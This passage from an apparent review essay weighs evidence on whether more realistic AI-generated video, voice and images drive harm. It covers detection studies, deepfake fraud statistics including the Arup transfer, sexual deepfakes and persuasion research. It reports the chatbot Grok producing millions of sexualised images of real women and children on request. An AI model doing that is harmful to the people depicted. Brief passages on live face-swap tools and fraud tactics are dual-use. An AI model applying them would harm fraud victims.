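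The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates the findings. Shykula and colleagues call 52.6% "near chance", but the students labelled only 24% of real clips as fake, so they could tell the two apart to some extent (a d′ of roughly 0.75). The claim does hold for LTX clips made from an image, which students called fake 25.2% of the time, practically the same rate as for real clips. If every answer is treated as independent, the 90% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 47% to 54%, which would pass an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points.

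The same students caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, made mainly with face-swapping, lip-synching and face-animation tools. They recognised real clips about equally well in all three collections, so the new fakes themselves were harder to detect.

Of the seven generators, Grok Imagine had the highest rating on a public preference leaderboard and HunyuanVideo had the lowest, yet HunyuanVideo's clips fooled people far more often. Using preference ratings to estimate danger would have put these two models in the wrong order.

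Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, gave nine generators the first frames of real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. A forger could do the same with a genuine news photograph. Reviewers identified 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as generated, but only 52.9% of those from commercial ones and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. In the public-speaking test, people had caught commercial generators' clips more often than open-source ones. A generator that is convincing for one kind of scene may not be for another, so a single realism score per model is of limited use. Locating a perceptual threshold would also require comparing these shares with how often the reviewers mistook real clips for generated ones.

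### Software that checks video

Automated detectors don't currently make up for people's weaknesses in spotting fakes. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on older fakes. The best gave a fake clip a higher suspicion score than a real one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining that detector on clips from HunyuanVideo greatly improved its results on three of four commercial generators, but retraining it on LTX clips made its results worse on average.

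Three of the detectors did comparatively well on LTX clips made from an image, which people could not distinguish from real ones. Software can evidently use traces that people don't see, but those traces may not survive on social media. When Liang and colleagues simulated how videos circulate there, the average share of fakes caught by AI models trained specifically to detect them fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

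### Physical detail and sound

People do much better when a clip shows hands and materials up close. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used ASMR videos, a genre of quiet tapping, brushing and cutting that some viewers find soothing. Ten annotators, including some video-generation researchers, judged whether clips were real or generated, with sound where available. They averaged 87.5% accuracy, and 81.25% on clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, the hardest generator to detect. The best AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged about 71%.

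The fakes contained some striking mistakes. In one, a tomato kept its shape after being sliced, and in another the knife went into the person's hand. Sora 2 often added human speech where there should have been the sound of an object. AI models' accuracy on Sora 2 and Veo clips rose by about five points on average when they were given the sound.

The human result should be read with some caution because there were only ten annotators. Their reported F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged clips that were fake, is 70. That is too low to be consistent with an accuracy of 87.5% on equal numbers of real and fake clips. Even so, Veo 3.1 fooled people far less often here than in the public-speaking test, where they caught fewer than half of its fakes. A person talking in front of a plain background gives a generator few chances to get the physics wrong.

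Most of the other experiments used silent clips, so they may underestimate how well people detect fakes with sound. But viewers don't necessarily treat a bad soundtrack as a sign of a fake. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, people liked a video less when its sound was out of sync with the picture (an average rating of 3.83, compared with 4.23). But unless the picture was obviously wrong, people who saw an altered version were not much more likely to say that the video had been digitally altered.

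### Familiar faces and unconscious reactions

Viewers might react to a fake without being aware of it. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a reaction by recording the brain activity and eye movements of 24 people as they watched 104 silent clips of about 13 seconds each. The clips included genuine footage, face swaps and real look-alikes of celebrities. After each clip, the viewers said whether it showed the person named beforehand, such as Barack Obama. Nobody asked them whether the clip was real or fake, so the experiment tested how they judged likeness.

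Arisoy and colleagues found that viewers accepted 27% of the clips that did not actually show the named person. Look-alikes fooled viewers 8% of the time. Face swaps fooled them 32% of the time when the person was famous and 20% of the time when the person was an actor they had only just been introduced to. The researchers conclude that familiarity gave no protection.

Signal detection theory suggests that familiarity helped viewers tell real clips from fake, but also made them more willing to judge any clip genuine, so they accepted more fakes. Viewers also accepted 90% of the genuine clips of famous people, compared with 72% for the unfamiliar actors. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8 for famous people and 1.4 for the actors. Familiarity might well have both effects on someone who sees a relative on a video call.

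The recordings showed no significant difference between real clips and face swaps in brain activity or eye movements, which the paper interprets as a sign that the fakes also escaped unconscious detection. More likely, the measurements were too coarse, since they came from 20 people and mainly tracked broad states such as engagement and distraction. The viewers' brains must have registered some difference, because they rejected 70% of the face swaps and accepted 87% of the genuine clips. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) gives the eye-movement result some independent support, as it also found no difference in where its 40 participants looked, though its clips had no faces.

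Most of the face swaps came from Celeb-DF, a collection first published in 2020, so they are limited evidence about current tools. Viewers rejected only 46% of the deepfakes that the researchers had gathered from YouTube.

### Longer clips

Longer clips should be harder to fake. Suppose, for illustration, that each second has a 5% chance of containing a visible flaw. Then 23% of five-second clips would have at least one, as would 95% of one-minute clips. In practice, flaws probably cluster in difficult moments, such as when a hand passes in front of a face, so a minute of someone sitting still might be easier to fake than five seconds of juggling.

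There is little direct evidence on how clip length affects detection. Xue and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's ability to judge videos varied with length, but the main tests of current generators used clips of about five seconds. *MOZAIC* (2026) tested AI checkers on three-second and six-second clips. On one task, the checkers at first seemed to do 5–8 percentage points better on the longer clips. That difference almost disappeared after excluding one generator, which appeared only among the short clips and which every checker nearly always got wrong.

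A forger can also avoid long takes by cutting between short ones, as most edited video does. The face then has to stay the same across the cuts, and professional users were still complaining in November 2026 about faces that changed.

### Live calls

In a live face swap, software replaces the attacker's face in the webcam video and sends the result through a virtual camera, a program that the calling app treats as an ordinary webcam. As in voice conversion, the attacker supplies the replies and their timing, which avoids much of the problem that fully automated AI agents face.

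The technical requirements are modest. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes two tools, FaceShifter and DeepFaceLive. FaceShifter needs a single photograph of the person to be copied. It took 11 to 12 minutes to process ten minutes of high-definition video, and would run in real time at a lower resolution. DeepFaceLive gives better results at high resolution but takes more work to set up.

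Attackers can't swap just any two faces convincingly. For the gaze-tracking paper, researchers used software to pair similar faces, but some pairs still looked poor, so they resorted to trial and error. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) matched attackers and targets by gender and ethnic group because mismatches in these spoil a swap most reliably. Someone impersonating a particular manager may therefore need an accomplice who resembles that manager. Faking a romantic partner is easier because the attacker can choose whichever face fits best.

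Some automated systems test callers by asking them to perform an action on camera and checking the response. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tried such checks against two live face-swapping tools in October 2026. Its six volunteers, all from one broad ethnic group, were too few to reliably estimate how often swapped faces pass.

The evidence on how well people spot faked video calls is mostly indirect. A small, compressed picture should hide flaws, and someone who expects to see a colleague has little reason to look for them. But a suspicious person can ask the caller to stand up or turn sideways. Romance-scam gangs already use brief calls with swapped faces, and an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent money to fraudsters after a video call with faked colleagues. These cases show that faked calls can work, but not how often, because failed attempts seldom become public.

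### Which video uses have passed a perceptual threshold

The threshold used for images was 60% accuracy on single items, half of them generated. Some silent five-second clips have passed it, including Gen-4.5's stock scenes and the public speakers that LTX 2.3 and Wan 2.2 generated from a real frame. The everyday clips that Xue and colleagues tested narrowly miss it, at 62.5% accuracy. Veo 3.1 and HunyuanVideo are too close to 60% to classify, because each figure has a margin of error of about five points. At a stricter threshold of 55%, LTX 2.3 would still pass, Gen-4.5 would pass only for subjects such as animals and architecture, and Wan 2.2 would be too close to classify.

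Generated close-up clips of objects being handled, with sound, did not pass as real when Wang and colleagues tested them. Older face swaps of celebrities did not pass either. The newest generator in the public-speaking test came out in March 2026, so current models may do better on any of these kinds of video.

Much less is known about videos in which a generated voice and face have to match, clips longer than 15 seconds, and live calls. A fraudster may not need to keep up a fake video for long, because he can turn on the camera for five seconds, blame a bad connection and continue by voice.

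## Fraud: when people and automated checks accept a fake

Fraud should fit the threshold model better than any other misuse, because somebody has to believe the fake, the fraudster wants a profit, and a successful fraud causes a dollar loss that the victim can report. If better fakes had made a large class of scams profitable, we should see a jump in the crime statistics.

### What the official figures count

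The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where people in the US report online crime. They filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) "AI related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. Victims who never realised that a voice was cloned won't mention it, and the FBI thinks many investment victims are in that position. The label can also overcount, since a complaint about a bogus trading platform advertised as using AI to pick stocks would presumably get it even if the fraudsters didn't use AI to generate anything. It also doesn't separate messages written by a chatbot from fake voices and faces.

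| Type of crime | All losses | AI-labelled complaints | AI-labelled losses | AI-labelled share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649m | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2,135m | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Romance and family distress | $929m | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | 260 | $7.1m | 0.9% |
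| Employment | $363m | 691 | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Identity theft | $186m | 460 | $1.6m | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877m | 22,364 | $893.3m | 4.3% |

Investment scams account for $632 million, or about 71%, of the AI-labelled losses. The FBI says scammers use AI in these schemes to generate thousands of different conversations and to fake endorsements by celebrities or company heads. Only the fake endorsements depend on realistic pictures or sound, and the figures don't show how much of the loss involved them.

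In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment. Losses averaged $224,000 in the cases labelled as involving AI, compared with $123,000 across all business email compromise cases. The AI-labelled losses may be larger because fraudsters save their fakes for bigger targets, but a company that loses more also has more reason to investigate and discover that AI was involved.

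People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-labelled complaints and bore 39% of the losses, compared with 20% and 37% for all complaints. Older adults trusted generated faces more in Washburn and colleagues' experiment. These figures show no clear sign of that effect, but older victims may also be less likely to suspect AI.

Surveys reach people who never file a complaint. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), funded by banks, technology companies and telecoms firms, surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 US adults. Six percent had personally lost money to a scam in 2025. Gallup extrapolates from their answers to estimate national losses of $68 billion, more than four times what the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recorded. Respondents, who were often guessing, said that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. This is over five times the FBI's share, probably because Gallup asked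 about AI directly, while the FBI relies on victims to mention it.

Victims had reported only 13% of the scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year. These figures differ about thirtyfold, and AI's share would have to be estimated separately.

### The Arup transfer

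In January 2024 an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. A deepfake of the officer gave instructions on the call, and the employee authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million). According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, the money went to five local accounts in 15 transfers within a week.

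The official account is in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written reply to a legislator. It does not name the company, but the South China Morning Post does. Police believe the fraudsters made the video in advance from public clips of the executive, so there was no real interaction with the employee. The fraudsters then ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message.

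This makes the case technically less impressive than it sounds, because a recording does not have to reply at the right moment, which was difficult for spoken AI systems. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) describes a call in which every participant except the employee was a synthetic avatar, which could suggest that several convincing fakes were generated live. Tools available by early 2024 were good enough for this fraud, at least against one employee who expected to see the boss.

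In May 2024 an employee at another multinational had a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes with a fake chief financial officer, then sent almost HK$4 million. Police think the fraudsters again played altered versions of public videos.

In the first five months of 2024, reports of online fraud in the city rose by less than 1%, but losses rose more. A police source told the South China Morning Post that the two deepfakes were part of the reason. Together they cost HK$204 million, about 13% of all online fraud losses in the same months of 2023. Because one transfer can be so large, total losses can jump without any change in how often fakes succeed.

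In 2025, fraudsters used a deepfake to pose as a victim's acquaintance and diverted HK$145 million in virtual assets, the largest single fraud of the year's first nine months, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. Between January and May 2026, Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake scams among 11,565 technology crimes, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026).

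Generators improved throughout this period, but the known cases are few, and some are very large. This pattern looks more like careful preparation for valuable targets than the rush of new fraudsters that the profit model predicts once an average attempt is profitable. However, police can count only the deepfakes that somebody recognises, so they may be missing cheaper and less conspicuous frauds.

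### Relatives in trouble and false officials

US victims reported losing just over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a loved one in an emergency. That is about 0.6% of the AI-labelled losses. Raza nevertheless cites the FBI's annual reports in calling voice-clone scam calls the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported financial loss. Those reports can't establish a growth rate, because the FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024. Raza also suspects, more plausibly, that some cloned calls are counted under other crimes, such as business email compromise.

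The low figure may reflect shame and poor reporting, but this fraud is also likely to be harder to run in bulk than an investment scam. The fraudster needs a recording of the right person and has to reach that person's family, who may know the voice very well. Cloning isn't essential either, because a panicked parent might pay a sobbing stranger without it. The FBI's figure does not show how many victims would have refused a worse imitation. In December 2025 the bureau also warned of altered "proof-of-life" media in fake kidnappings, where a convincing picture might replace the voice.

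Someone posing as an official usually needs only general realism. Americans aged 60 and over filed 3,517 complaints about government impersonation in 2023, 4,521 in 2024 and 8,628 in 2025. Their losses rose from $180 million to $208 million and then $413 million over the same years.

The losses labelled as AI-related give little evidence that this increase is the jump in the model, though it looks like it. AI-labelled government impersonation cost victims of all ages $7.1 million in 2025. Even if all of those losses were new and fell on people over 60, they would explain only 3% of that group's $205 million increase. For AI to account for the whole increase, about 97% of the AI cases would have to lack the label. That is conceivable, because victims rarely learn who called them, but there is no evidence for it.

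Hong Kong police also tracked a related kind of fake: online videos in which officials and celebrities seem to recommend investments. They identified 21 between November 2023 and May 2024, 20 of them in the first three months. Platforms removed all 21 at the police's request, and by June 2024 nobody in the city had reported losing money as a direct result.

### Receipts, identity papers and insurance photographs

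Forged receipts should provide an unusually clear test of whether output quality limits fraud. Early image generators garbled text, so the receipts they produced were useless. Later ones could print a legible shop name and a column of prices. If poor text was all that prevented this fraud, the number of generated receipts should have gone from almost none to many soon after the text improved.

The official statistics can't show whether that happened. Neither the FBI's 26 crime types nor Hong Kong's breakdown of technology crimes includes a category for forged receipts or insurance photographs. The victims are mostly employers, shops and insurers, which may refuse or write off a false claim without telling the police. Tan and colleagues' experiment, described in the section on images, measured how well people and software detected such fakes around the end of 2025, but it didn't include older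 generators for comparison.

Companies that sell fraud detection also publish figures, which need careful reading. The legislator who prompted the Hong Kong government's reply cited an unnamed study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in early 2024. Police had recorded three cases since they began counting in 2023. Both could be true if the study counted attempts blocked by identity-checking software and the police counted frauds that came to their attention. But a tenfold rise in blocked attempts could come from better software, new customers or a very small starting number. To tell these causes apart, a company would have to publish how many documents it checked, what share it flagged and how it confirmed the forgeries. It would also need to run the same detector on documents from before the rise.

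A generator adds to the harm only where it improves on the tools forgers already had. A patient person could change the total on a receipt with ordinary photo-editing software long before models could produce legible text. Legible text may therefore have mattered mostly because it reduced the time and skill a forgery required. If so, more people would try, but each attempt might be no more likely to succeed than a careful forgery was before.

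There is one official case involving identity checks. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a Hong Kong syndicate allegedly used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for loans online. The case involved HK$200,000, a thousandth of the Arup loss, and police arrested nine people. The government's account does not show how many applications lenders rejected or whether software or staff approved the loans. If the swapped faces did get loans approved, at least some lenders' checks were weak enough to accept fakes made with the tools of 2022 or 2023, before many of the later gains in quality.

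### How an automated check turns a score into a decision

A bank's voice system compares a caller's voice with a stored recording of the customer and calculates a similarity score. A face system does the same with a new picture and the photograph on an identity document. Both accept any score above a set threshold. Some systems also calculate a separate score for signs that the caller's voice or the new picture is artificial.

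Suppose that forgeries made with a particular tool get scores that follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the line is at 3. The acceptance rate is then

a = Φ(μ − 3)

where μ is the forgeries' average score and Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability. All the numbers here are invented. The table also shows what happens if the bank moves the line to 4.

| Average forgery score | Accepted with the line at 3 | Accepted with the line at 4 |
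|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 16% |
| 4 | 84% | 50% |

The forgeries improve by the same amount from each row to the next. With the line at 3, the first step adds about 2 percentage points to the acceptance rate and the third adds 34. The first step multiplies the acceptance rate by 17, but a bank that looked only at successful forgeries would hardly notice it.

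The less the scores vary, the more abrupt the change is. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, raising the average score from 2 to 3 would raise the acceptance rate from 2% to 50%. So if a tool's forgeries are all about equally good, a check with a fixed cutoff can behave almost like a true threshold.

Raising the line also turns away more genuine customers. If their scores average 5 with the same standard deviation of 1, a line at 3 turns away 2% of them and a line at 4 turns away 16%. Moving the line from 3 to 4 offsets only a one-point rise in the forgeries' scores. Once forgeries score as well as real customers, no line can separate them, and the bank needs another kind of evidence, such as a call back to a known number.

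The qualities of a clone that raise the software's score may differ from those that persuade a listener. Tang and Groh's test showed that a clone can pass a similarity check even when it isn't good enough to fool a person, so the check for artificial speech has to stop it.

### Detectors and newer generators

Automated detectors learn the traces left by the generators in their training data, and they usually do much worse on fakes from other sources. The detectors described in the sections on images and video did poorly on fakes from recent generators.

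Raza's review of 438 papers on deepfake detection finds the same weakness even in the most heavily studied category, altered videos of public figures, where detectors trained on one collection lose a lot of accuracy on another. The review also suggests that researchers have barely tested the conditions that matter most for phone fraud. Of the 389 papers about a specific threat, 71% dealt with public figures' faces and 28.5% with audio, nearly all of it pre-recorded, and none dealt mainly with live calls. Raza sorted the papers by keywords, without a hand-checked sample, and the search turned up little from security conferences, so the review may have missed or misclassified some papers on live calls. Banks and phone companies may also have unpublished results.

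In the illustration, a new generator could move the average forgery score from 0 to 3 in a single release. This could happen even if the fakes looked and sound no better to people, as long as they carried traces the detector had never learned. Retraining the detector on the new fakes can lower the average again until the next generator appears. Software's acceptance of fakes may therefore jump and fall back repeatedly while the fidelity people perceive rises smoothly.

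### Why reported losses are rising

Better fakes are one possible explanation for the increase in fraud, but there are several others. The simplest is that fraud of every kind has increased. Losses reported to the FBI grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022, increases of 64% and 49%. Cheap commercial voice cloning didn't spread until 2023, and convincing video came later, so something other than realistic fakes was clearly enough to drive losses up quickly. Growth has been slower since the fakes improved, at between 21% and 33% a year in the three years after 2022.

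Organised investment fraud accounts for a large part of the total. Cryptocurrency investment scams alone cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI attributes them largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run the scams. These groups use AI, but they also rely on cheap coerced labour and a quick way to move money, neither of which depends on better fake images or voices.

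Reporting may have changed as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts the number of complaints in 2024 at 859,532, so complaints rose by 17% in 2025 while the average loss per complaint rose by only 7%. There may have been more victims, or victims may have been more willing to report. If the share of victims who report rose from 13% to 15%, for example, reported losses would rise by about 15% even if fraud did not increase. Some of the FBI's figures almost certainly reflect a change in recording. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose seventeenfold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, and phishing of older people is unlikely to have grown that much.

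Lower costs and easier tools are the hardest explanation to separate from better fakes. In its account of investment scams, the FBI emphasizes volume, with thousands of conversations generated quickly. Raza plausibly argues that voice-clone scams did not exist at their current scale before consumer voice tools, but these tools are both more realistic and far easier to use than earlier ones.

Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if all the losses labelled as involving AI had been new that year, AI in all its forms would explain 21% of the rise. The true share could be higher, because many victims don't recognise AI, or much lower, because some of the labelled scams would have worked without it.

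Hong Kong's totals have not risen consistently as generators improved either. The Star's *Hong Kong tech crimes are dropping* (2026) reports that losses from technology crime rose by 23.2% in 2025, although the number of cases fell by 6.9%. In the first five months of 2026, cases fell by 13.9% and losses by 17.1%. Losses can therefore fall while generators improve, though better defences could explain the decline, since police had added AI analysis to their scam-checking app in October 2025.

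Growth in organised fraud is the best-supported explanation for most of the increase in the US. Better fakes have probably added to losses from false endorsements and impersonated executives, but nobody can yet reliably estimate by how much.

### Does any dataset show a threshold?

None of these datasets shows whether fraud rises sharply once fakes reach a certain quality. The FBI's AI-labelled complaints and Gallup's survey each cover only one year, so neither can show a trend. Hong Kong has counted deepfake fraud separately since 2023, but it recorded three cases by May 2024 and none in early 2026, which is far too few to show a trend either. None of the three records how realistic the fakes were or how many attempts failed.

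This absence is weak evidence against a threshold, because a national total of $20.9 billion could easily hide a sudden rise in one kind of fraud.

Banks and identity-checking companies are better placed to find a threshold because their systems score every attempt, including those they reject. If a company kept the scores, later marked which attempts were fraudulent and noted when new generators came out, it could plot the forgeries' average score against the acceptance rate month by month. The plot would still omit undiscovered frauds, which would tend to be the best fakes.

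## Where realism matters less: sexual imagery and political persuasion

A scam fails if the victim doesn't believe the fake, but a fake sexual image can humiliate the person it shows even when everyone knows it is fake. A fake political video can also damage someone's reputation among viewers who have just read a warning that it is a deepfake. Even crude fakes of these kinds therefore probably do significant harm. More realistic ones can still do more, and some related harms, such as confusion among child-abuse investigators, depend heavily on realism.

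### Images that everyone knows are fake

Around New Year 2026, people used the chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Grok made about three million sexualised images in roughly two weeks, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to researchers cited in 404 Media's *'The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt'*. Some users posted their requests publicly on the social network X, so anyone who saw the exchange knew a chatbot had made the picture.

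Dawn reported that Samantha Smith, one of the women, told the BBC she felt dehumanised. She knew the undressed body was not hers, but said "it looked like me and it felt like me". When she posted about it, other users asked Grok for more pictures of her. In AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026), the philosophy lecturer Daisy Dixon calls the images an assault and describes wanting to hide. Jess Davies had spoken to dozens of victims of explicit deepfakes before strangers made them of her, but she writes that nothing had prepared her for watching it happen in public.

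The pictures could do all of this harm without fooling anyone. They used the women's likenesses without consent and showed them what strangers wanted to do to them. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that victims feel humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control even when the material is entirely synthetic. It also notes that offenders make new images of people whose abuse ended long ago.

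Sexual deepfakes can also damage reputations even when people know they are fake. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), based on interviews with 15 women, describes how communities blame and shun women more readily than men in such cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests one reason is that people often keep their first emotional response to a picture after learning that it is fake.

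A picture that everyone knows is fake can still look completely real, so these accounts don't show that fidelity is irrelevant. Images that look fake would be a better test. A friend told Kylie Brewer, the woman in the 404 Media article, that the AI nudes of her "don't look real", and she was still badly hurt by them. But harassers had used the nudes to open an account in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, and at least one stranger was unsure whether the account was hers. Her distress may have come partly from the possibility that people might believe it was.

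When sexual images are used to humiliate someone, likeness probably matters more than general realism, since viewers have to know whom the picture shows. Crudely pasting a photograph of the victim's face onto another body can be enough to identify them, and so can a caption with their name. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a student who opened a social media account in a teacher's name and posted sexual deepfakes there, using the teacher's wedding photographs. If humiliation has a harm threshold, it is roughly the point at which people recognise the victim, and forgers could reach that point with photo-editing software long before image generators existed.

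In South Korea, sexual deepfakes mainly became easier to make. Earlier abusers edited pictures by hand, while later ones could send an ordinary photograph to an automated Telegram account and get a sexual image back within seconds. Prices were as low as 2,000 won (about $1.50) for an image and 13,000 won (about $10) for a video. According to Raza, the wave of school deepfakes exposed in August 2024 involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. Few teenagers would have had the skill or patience to make such images by hand.

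### What realism adds

Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, interviewed 15 Australian adults who had experienced sexual deepfake abuse and 10 who had committed it. The victims described much the same distress, damaged relationships and lost reputation as people whose real intimate pictures have leaked. They also worried about whether others would think the images were real, and the burden of proving otherwise fell on them. That burden depends on realism, because nobody has to prove that an obvious cartoon is fake. The interviews took place in June 2024, and current generators may have increased the burden since then.

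Blackmail can work before anyone except the victim has seen the picture. One woman told Flynn and colleagues that she had severe anxiety because someone might share such an image at any moment. A victim who gives in is predicting how family, classmates or coworkers would react, and she may expect some to believe the image and others to mock her whether they believe it or not. Even a crude fake therefore has some power as a threat, though a realistic one has more.

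Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, worry in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that extortion gangs will adopt these tools. Gangs could then threaten children who had never sent anyone an intimate picture. Children in the UK are already reporting more suspected fakes. In the first half of 2026, a removal service for under-18s received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The figures include ordinary photo editing as well as AI, and they don't show how many of the children faced blackmail.

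Realism matters to investigators because they have to decide whether a picture shows a real child who needs help. The foundation's analysts used to recognise many AI images by their polished look, but this became unreliable in 2025 as more of the images were grainy and badly lit, like real photographs. Police who can't tell the difference may search for a child who doesn't exist, or set aside a photograph of a real victim. This harm should be close to zero while fakes are obvious, then rise steeply as they become harder to recognise.

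### Why the count of abuse videos rose

According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, analysts found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The foundation's *Full feature-length AI films of child sexual abuse will be ‘inevitable’* (2025) gives half-year figures that help date the rise more closely. In the table, the figure for the second half of each year is the annual total minus the first-half figure.

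| Period | AI-generated abuse videos found |
|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 2 |
| July–December 2024 | 11 |
| January–June 2025 | 1,286 |
| July–December 2025 | 2,157 |

The count rose more than a hundredfold from one half-year to the next, then by about 70%. Of the misuse figures described so far, this comes closest to the sudden rise a quality threshold would produce.

The quality of synthetic abuse videos improved at the same time as access to the tools for making them. The first fully synthetic video that Internet Watch Foundation analysts saw, in early 2024, was little more than a jerky series of stills. By mid-2025 they were finding videos they could not distinguish from real footage. According to the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, developers released several open-source video models in 2025, which offenders quickly adopted. Websites also appeared that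 need only one photograph of a child. The foundation adds that its totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports.

Some offenders seem to have switched from stills to video. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, only 14% more than the year before. The number of stills must therefore have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586, while videos went from almost none to 43% of the total. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the foundation then found 6,310 stills in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

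The way the foundation counts could also exaggerate the jump. The 3,443 figure includes only videos that analysts judged photorealistic. Less realistic material goes into a separate category, which contained one AI video in 2025. If offenders were already making videos in 2024 that were too crude to be judged photorealistic, better tools would have raised the count even if offenders made no more videos than before.

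The most likely explanation is that the open-source models of 2025 were the first to offer both quality and easy access. The earliest AI abuse videos were face swaps that analysts already found convincing, but they found very few of them, so quality alone is an unlikely explanation. Easy access alone is also unlikely, since a generator that produced only jerky stills would not have attracted many users. A breakdown of the videos by generator would help test this. If almost none came from equally realistic models that run only on a company's servers, behind its safeguards, access must matter a great deal.

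This kind of threshold can exist even if nobody is deceived. Offenders want realism for its own sake, and the foundation's analysts have seen them celebrate each technical advance that increases it. Production can therefore grow rapidly once the output satisfies the people making it.

### How much visible flaws reduce credibility

Political fakes are meant to change what people believe about a person or an event, so realism ought to help them. The best way to measure how much would be to show people the same message in fakes of varying quality. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, searched five databases in April 2024 and found 22 studies on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour, none of which examined technical quality.

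*Is Seeing Believing?*, by David Wegmann and colleagues, comes closer. It reports three preregistered experiments with US adults, using a video in which an unknown presenter explains how viruses work. Viewers rated how accurate, authentic and believable the message was, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, with 333 people, a ghostly double image over the video lowered average credibility from 6.2 to 5.8. The second, with 355 people, tested a fainter double image, an echo on the voice, and sound that lagged the picture by a second. None of these significantly lowered credibility compared with the unaltered video. The third, with 365 people, used actual deepfakes. A synthetic face or a synthetic voice alone made no significant difference, but the two together lowered credibility from 6.18 to 5.64.

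That drop is about 9% of the scale's range, though 54% of people who saw the full deepfake said someone had digitally altered the video. Many viewers evidently noticed something wrong and still found the message credible. The paper says visual distortions and deepfake flaws "reliably" lower credibility, which is too strong given the second experiment.

The results may not carry over to political attacks. The presenter was giving accurate information on a neutral subject, so viewers had little reason to doubt it. They might be much less forgiving of a flawed video showing their preferred candidate taking a bribe. Each version was also a single video, made with 2023 tools.

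### Deepfakes compared with text and crude edits

The evidence is mixed on whether deepfakes work better than written lies. They should work much better if realism is very important for persuasion. Only six of the studies that Ching and colleagues found compare deepfakes with other forms of misinformation. In two, deepfakes created false memories no more effectively than text. In another two, people found deepfakes no more credible than text, and one of these also tested "cheapfakes", crude edits made with ordinary software. The remaining two found deepfakes more vivid and credible than text, with or without a photograph. A separate experiment found that people were more likely to share deepfakes than cheapfakes or faked audio.

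A deepfake can also influence people who do not believe it. In one of the reviewed experiments, a deepfake of a politician worsened people's opinion of the politician even though they did not find the video credible.

The studies that found no advantage over text are hard to interpret because their fakes may have been poor. Only four of the 20 experiments in the review reported testing the fake's quality by checking whether viewers found it believable. All the studies measured effects immediately after viewing. Ching and colleagues raise the possibility of a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message but forget why they discounted it. If this happens, crude fakes would become as persuasive as realistic ones over time, which would flatten the harm curve further.

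### Viewers who know the video is fake

Researchers can use warnings to test what a fake can do when people have good reason to disbelieve it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used a video in which a fictional local official appeared to admit on a hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. Some viewers saw a real recording of an actor, others saw a version with a different actor's face swapped in, and a control group saw the real recording with noise covering the confession.

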